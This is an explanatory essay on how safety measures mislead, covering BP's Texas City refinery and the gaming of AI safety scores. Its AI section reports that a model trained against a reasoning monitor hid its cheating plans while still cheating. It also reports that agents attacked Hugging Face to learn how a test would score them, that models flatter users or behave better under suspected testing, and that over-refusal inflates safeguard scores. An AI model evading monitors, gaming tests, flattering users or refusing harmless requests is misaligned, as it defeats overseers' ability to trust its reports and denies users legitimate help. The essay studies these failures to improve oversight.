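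Suppose the agent fails 31 tasks in March and 30 in April. The March result alone requires no action, but the two results together require the owner to freeze the agent's permissions within one working day. Suppose also that a new model fails 140 of its 5,000 release tasks in May. Its measured failure rate of 2.8 per cent is below 3 per cent, but it still doesn't meet the release limit, because a model with a true rate above 3 per cent could easily get the same result.

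## When the measure becomes the goal: Texas City and AI safety scores

A manager whose AI agent may fail at most 33 test tasks a month can meet that limit by making the agent safer or by changing what counts as a failure. Managers in older industries have faced the same choice for decades. BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, is probably the best-documented case of a safety measure misleading the people who relied on it.

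### A "best ever" injury rate

In July 2004 managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the company's head of refining that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid burst from a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 people.

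Other figures had been getting worse while the injury rate improved, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report. Incidents in which material escaped from the equipment meant to contain it rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage safety.

The injury rate measured personal safety, which mostly concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and depends on different things, such as sound pipes and working alarms. Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 40 a year to 30 by improving ladders and footwear, while neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20, there will be no major explosion, and the injury figures will show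 only the improvement.

The injury rate affected decisions at BP. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". The site's business plan, dated two days earlier, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

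At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that other companies had made the same mistake. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar one. The CSB found that the regulator's focus on inspecting sites with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rare catastrophes.

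Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, argues that the Baker report on Texas City sometimes confuses the distinction between personal and process safety with the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. The injury rate failed because it measured personal rather than process safety, although people often take Texas City as a lesson about lagging indicators. The count of escaped material was also a lagging indicator, and it correctly indicated the danger.

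### Four tiers of process safety indicators

The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union to write a standard for process safety indicators together. The union left the drafting committee in 2009, protesting that its membership was unbalanced. API published the standard, known as RP 754, the next year as API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010). It sorts indicators into four tiers:

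| Tier | What it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the more serious consequences | Public reporting nationwide |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting nationwide |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a tank filling past its safe limit | Within the site |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as closing safety action items on time | Within the site |

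Tier 3 would probably have covered the events that preceded the explosion. In the five years before it, the liquid level rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

The rate for Tiers 1 and 2 has an agreed denominator, which Keim, a witness for API at a CSB hearing, explained as hours worked:

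rate = events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represents 100 people working for a year. AFPM, the trade association of American fuel and petrochemical manufacturers, publishes the totals. Refineries had 225 Tier 1 events in 2011 over about 290 million hours, a rate of 0.155. In 2022 they had 92 over about 270 million hours, a rate of 0.068, which is 56 per cent lower.

Nearly all of the fall came in two steps, from 0.155 to 0.100 in 2012, the second year of data, and from 0.104 to 0.063 in 2016. The rate showed no clear trend between those steps or after the second. The 2016 drop is too large to be chance, and it coincides with a new edition of the standard that changed the thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2, according to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the new thresholds, although refineries may well have become safer. Recounting a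 year of events under both sets of thresholds would show how much of the improvement came from the change.

### Whether the tiers predict serious accidents

Tier 1 events are too rare at a single refinery to be informative. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, reports a statistician's finding that many sites could detect nothing smaller than a doubling of the yearly rate. At the 2022 industry rate, a refinery with 1,000 workers would have about 0.7 Tier 1 events a year and none in half of all years. If its risk doubled, it would still have none in about a quarter of years.

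Tiers 3 and 4 provide more data, but each site defines its own indicators, so nobody can use them to compare refineries. Gomez also criticises the weak protection for employees who report near misses and what the top tiers leave out, including some releases where the controls "functioned as designed". In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB eventually accepted the standard's third edition as an adequate response, although the drafting committee still lacked regulators, community leaders and environmental groups.

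The evidence that injury rates are poor predictors of major accidents is fairly good. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched injury records with major chemical accidents at 1,086 American facilities. Facilities that had a serious accident, such as one causing a death, an evacuation or heavy damage, had injury rates 24 per cent lower than the rest. Differences between industries can help explain this gap. Poultry plants, for example, injure many workers but hold fewer dangerous chemicals than petrochemical plants. After adjusting for the hazards on site, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship in either direction, though facilities with very high injury rates may have been somewhat more likely to have chemical accidents that hurt people.

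Much less is known about whether the replacements do better. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* summarises a review of 174 documents that found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents. *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) also found little published empirical research and questioned how well many industrial indicators relate to the way accidents develop. RP 754 is a better choice in principle because the events it measures are much closer to explosions than minor injuries are. But that argument rests on plausibility, as does most of the case for AI models' safety scores.

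### Four routes from a good measure to a bad one

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people are judged by it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

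A safety score can be a weak proxy because measures usually combine what people care about with luck and irrelevant factors. Choosing the best score therefore also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 1,000 tasks each. Their true failure rates average 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.44 points to each result. The version with the lowest measured failure rate will typically score about 0.8 per cent, but its true rate will be about 1.3 per cent. This gap can arise without cheating, and testing the chosen version on new tasks would reveal it.

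A relationship that holds over the usual range can break down when people push the measure far beyond it. A refinery that reports 40 leaks is probably safer than a similar one that reports 80, but one that reports none may have stopped looking for them. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users seems to be an AI example. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and later said this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People usually prefer better answers, but a model trained harder on their approval can learn to please them instead of answering well.

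Some measures correlate with safety but do not cause it, so raising them does not improve safety. Completed checklists normally go with careful work, but at Texas City, staff checked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without carrying them out. They also checked off the hazard analysis for the trailers where people later died, though nobody had done a significant analysis. Ordering staff to complete more checklists would have improved the figures without making the refinery safer.

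People who know how the measure works can manipulate the number directly. A supervisor might persuade an injured worker not to report the injury, or describe a leak as a routine emission. More data will not correct this, because the people supplying the data are distorting it.

### How a target can hide near misses

Suppose a plant has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 60 per cent of them. Management then sets a target to reduce the number of reports and pays a bonus for meeting it.

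| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 200 | 210 |
| Share reported | 60% | 40% |
| Near misses reported | 120 | 84 |

Reports have fallen by 30 per cent, so the plant appears much safer, but the true number of near misses has risen by 5 per cent. Even if near misses had stayed at 200, a fall in the reported share from 60 to 42 per cent would have produced the same drop in reports.

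An auditor could check by finding near misses independently, for example from equipment recordings, and counting how many were reported. In a sample of 50 near misses from each year, the auditor would expect to find 30 reported before the target and 20 after it. That difference is just large enough to suggest that reporting has fallen. The samples are far too small to detect a 5 per cent rise in near misses, since the second is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 160 to 300. The audit would discredit the 30 per cent improvement but would not show how the number of near misses had changed.

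### Evidence from pay and contracts

The CSB found that BP's bonus schemes and managers' contracts used only personal safety measures to judge safety, and that BP raised bonuses at Texas City despite three deaths there in 2004. The refinery's 2005 plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, three appeared in no BP database and only two led to a safety investigation.

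The share of process safety action items that the Texas City refinery closed fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible said it had been falling since BP dropped the measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus had evidently affected the closure rate, but it is harder to say whether it had also made the refinery safer, because a ticked box at the site did not always mean that somebody had done the work.

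Wider studies find a great deal of under-reporting but offer less evidence that bonuses cause it. Tahira Probst and colleagues, in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), compared official injury logs with medical claims for 38 contractors on a large American construction site. Contractors with a poor safety climate, as measured by a staff survey, had left out 81 per cent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 per cent for those with a good climate. Because the study grouped contractors by attitudes to safety, it does not isolate the effect of money.

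A 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, described workers who feared losing rewards tied to low injury rates and employers who feared losing contract bids. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said they had felt pressure to undertreat injuries so that they would not have to be recorded. But when GAO reviewed research on safety incentive schemes in 2012, it found only two studies of their effect on reporting, and neither found a relationship. Experts told GAO that schemes rewarding low injury rates could still discourage reports. Such schemes plausibly lead to under-reporting, but nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much a given bonus causes.

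### Gaming AI safety scores

AI developers have similar incentives, because a good safety score can support a release, reassure customers and satisfy a regulator. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, a score improved or looked better for reasons other than safety, but few of these have been shown to be deliberate.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes an experiment on training against a measure. Bowen Baker and colleagues used one model to read another's written reasoning during coding tasks and flag plans to cheat. They then penalised the second model in training when its reasoning contained such plans. It learned to leave these plans out of its written reasoning but continued to cheat, so a developer who tracked only the number of flags would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

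Training *near* a test is harder to judge. Developers should teach models to respect boundaries, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2, but this becomes a problem if the model learns the features of the test instead of the general lesson. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer deliberately training on a published safety test to pass it, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders rarely see the training data.

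The best-known example of choosing which results to show involves a popularity ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. It ranked second, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the one it released to the public later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. A developer could also run many versions of a model through a safety test and publish the best result, and readers could not tell unless it also published the number of attempts.

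A developer can also choose not to publish a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Skipping the report may have been a reasonable use of staff time, but it means that published safety reports don't cover every model people use.

Narrower definitions have improved AI figures too, as they did for disengagements in self-driving cars. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a higher level of protection, Anthropic amended the security standard for that level. The new version no longer required protection against some insiders who already had access to systems handling the model's weights. Anthropic disclosed the change, and the old wording may have promised more than any company could deliver, because stopping a determined insider is extremely difficult. But the timing made it impossible for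 outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had corrected an unrealistic standard or loosened it for convenience. A developer could avoid that doubt by reporting its result under both the old and new standards.

Refusing too much is the easiest way to improve a safeguard score. Justin Cui and colleagues built *OR-Bench* (2025) from 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The models they tested that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A ranking based only on harmful requests would therefore mostly reward caution, although the correlation does not show that developers cause over-refusal on purpose.

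Unlike a refinery, an AI model can also manipulate the measures used to assess it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to find clues about how a test would score them, and models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. A developer therefore has to protect its measures from the model as well as from its staff.

### Remedies and how they fail

Paired measures discourage the simplest forms of gaming, because cheating on one number makes the other worse. A developer can pair the rate of harmful answers with the false-refusal rate, and time to remediation with the recurrence rate. OpenAI applied this idea to training with GPT-5 in 2025, when it began rewarding answers that were as helpful as possible within safety limits instead of treating refusal as the safe outcome. A developer can still game the pair by choosing easy harmless requests when it measures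 false refusals. Pairing also requires someone to act on both numbers, which BP failed to do even though it had tracked both its injury rate and its releases of material for years.

Outside audits can catch manipulation that a company's own figures conceal. The Baker Panel criticised BP for relying on internal auditors, and for audits that mainly checked whether required systems existed. Yet in March 2004, BP's auditors did report poor risk assessment and weak safety leadership across 35 parts of the company. BP's response concentrated on whether workers followed the rules. An auditor needs access to raw records and a way to make the company answer findings it would prefer to ignore.

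**Hidden and rotating tests** guard against training on the test. A developer could publish half of its scenarios and give the rest to an outside evaluator. If a model fails 2 per cent of 1,000 public scenarios and 6 per cent of 1,000 comparable hidden ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the public score probably overstates the model's safety. However, other researchers cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. Each use also reveals something about the questions, particularly if the developer receives detailed results, so the evaluator has to replace them regularly.

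**Separating learning from penalties** protects the information that the other remedies depend on. Aviation does this by limiting the use of voluntary reports for discipline. The head of Texas City did the opposite in 2004, when he promised a "culture of discipline" and more punishment for breaking rules. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the same principle applies to models, since punishing what the monitor could read taught the model to hide it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend against strong training pressure on written reasoning. A developer who follows this advice gives up a training signal that might have reduced some bad behaviour, just as an airline gives up some chances to punish carelessness.

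The separation cannot be complete. As with safe harbours for AI incident reports, a workable rule would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. It might also penalise a failure to report more heavily than an ordinary mistake.

Retiring a measure makes sense when every model scores nearly 100 per cent, when staff have learned to satisfy it without doing the work, or when it doesn't predict anything. Gomez called for using the industry's data to test which indicators have predictive value. AI developers could do this faster than refineries because they release models often and can collect millions of records. If a sandbox score does not predict which models cause more incidents per hour of comparable use, the developer should stop using it to justify releases. It should also publish the decision and the final results, so that retiring a measure doesn't become another way to hide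 poor performance.

### Whether a bad measure is better than none

These failures may make the case for measurement look weaker than it is. Without indicators, managers fall back on impressions, which are also open to bias and much harder for an outsider to challenge. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, argues in *Developing process safety indicators* that a few carefully chosen indicators can warn a company when its controls are deteriorating dangerously.

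Texas City mostly supports this view, because removing the refinery's own figures would have made the danger harder to see. Though imperfect, they revealed the rise in escaped material, the overdue action items and the failing equipment. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager showed colleagues that the site accounted for more than 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents that year.

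The injury rate is the exception. It was worse than no measure in one way, because executives saw it improving and decided not to intervene. It was still a good measure of injuries, and the harm came from using it to judge the risk of explosions.

An unproven AI safety score can therefore be useful if a developer treats good and bad results differently. A worse score is reason enough to investigate, because checking a false alarm takes only a little staff time. A better score should not be enough to cancel an audit, reduce monitoring or approve a release until the developer has checked it against evidence that nobody had an incentive to make look better.
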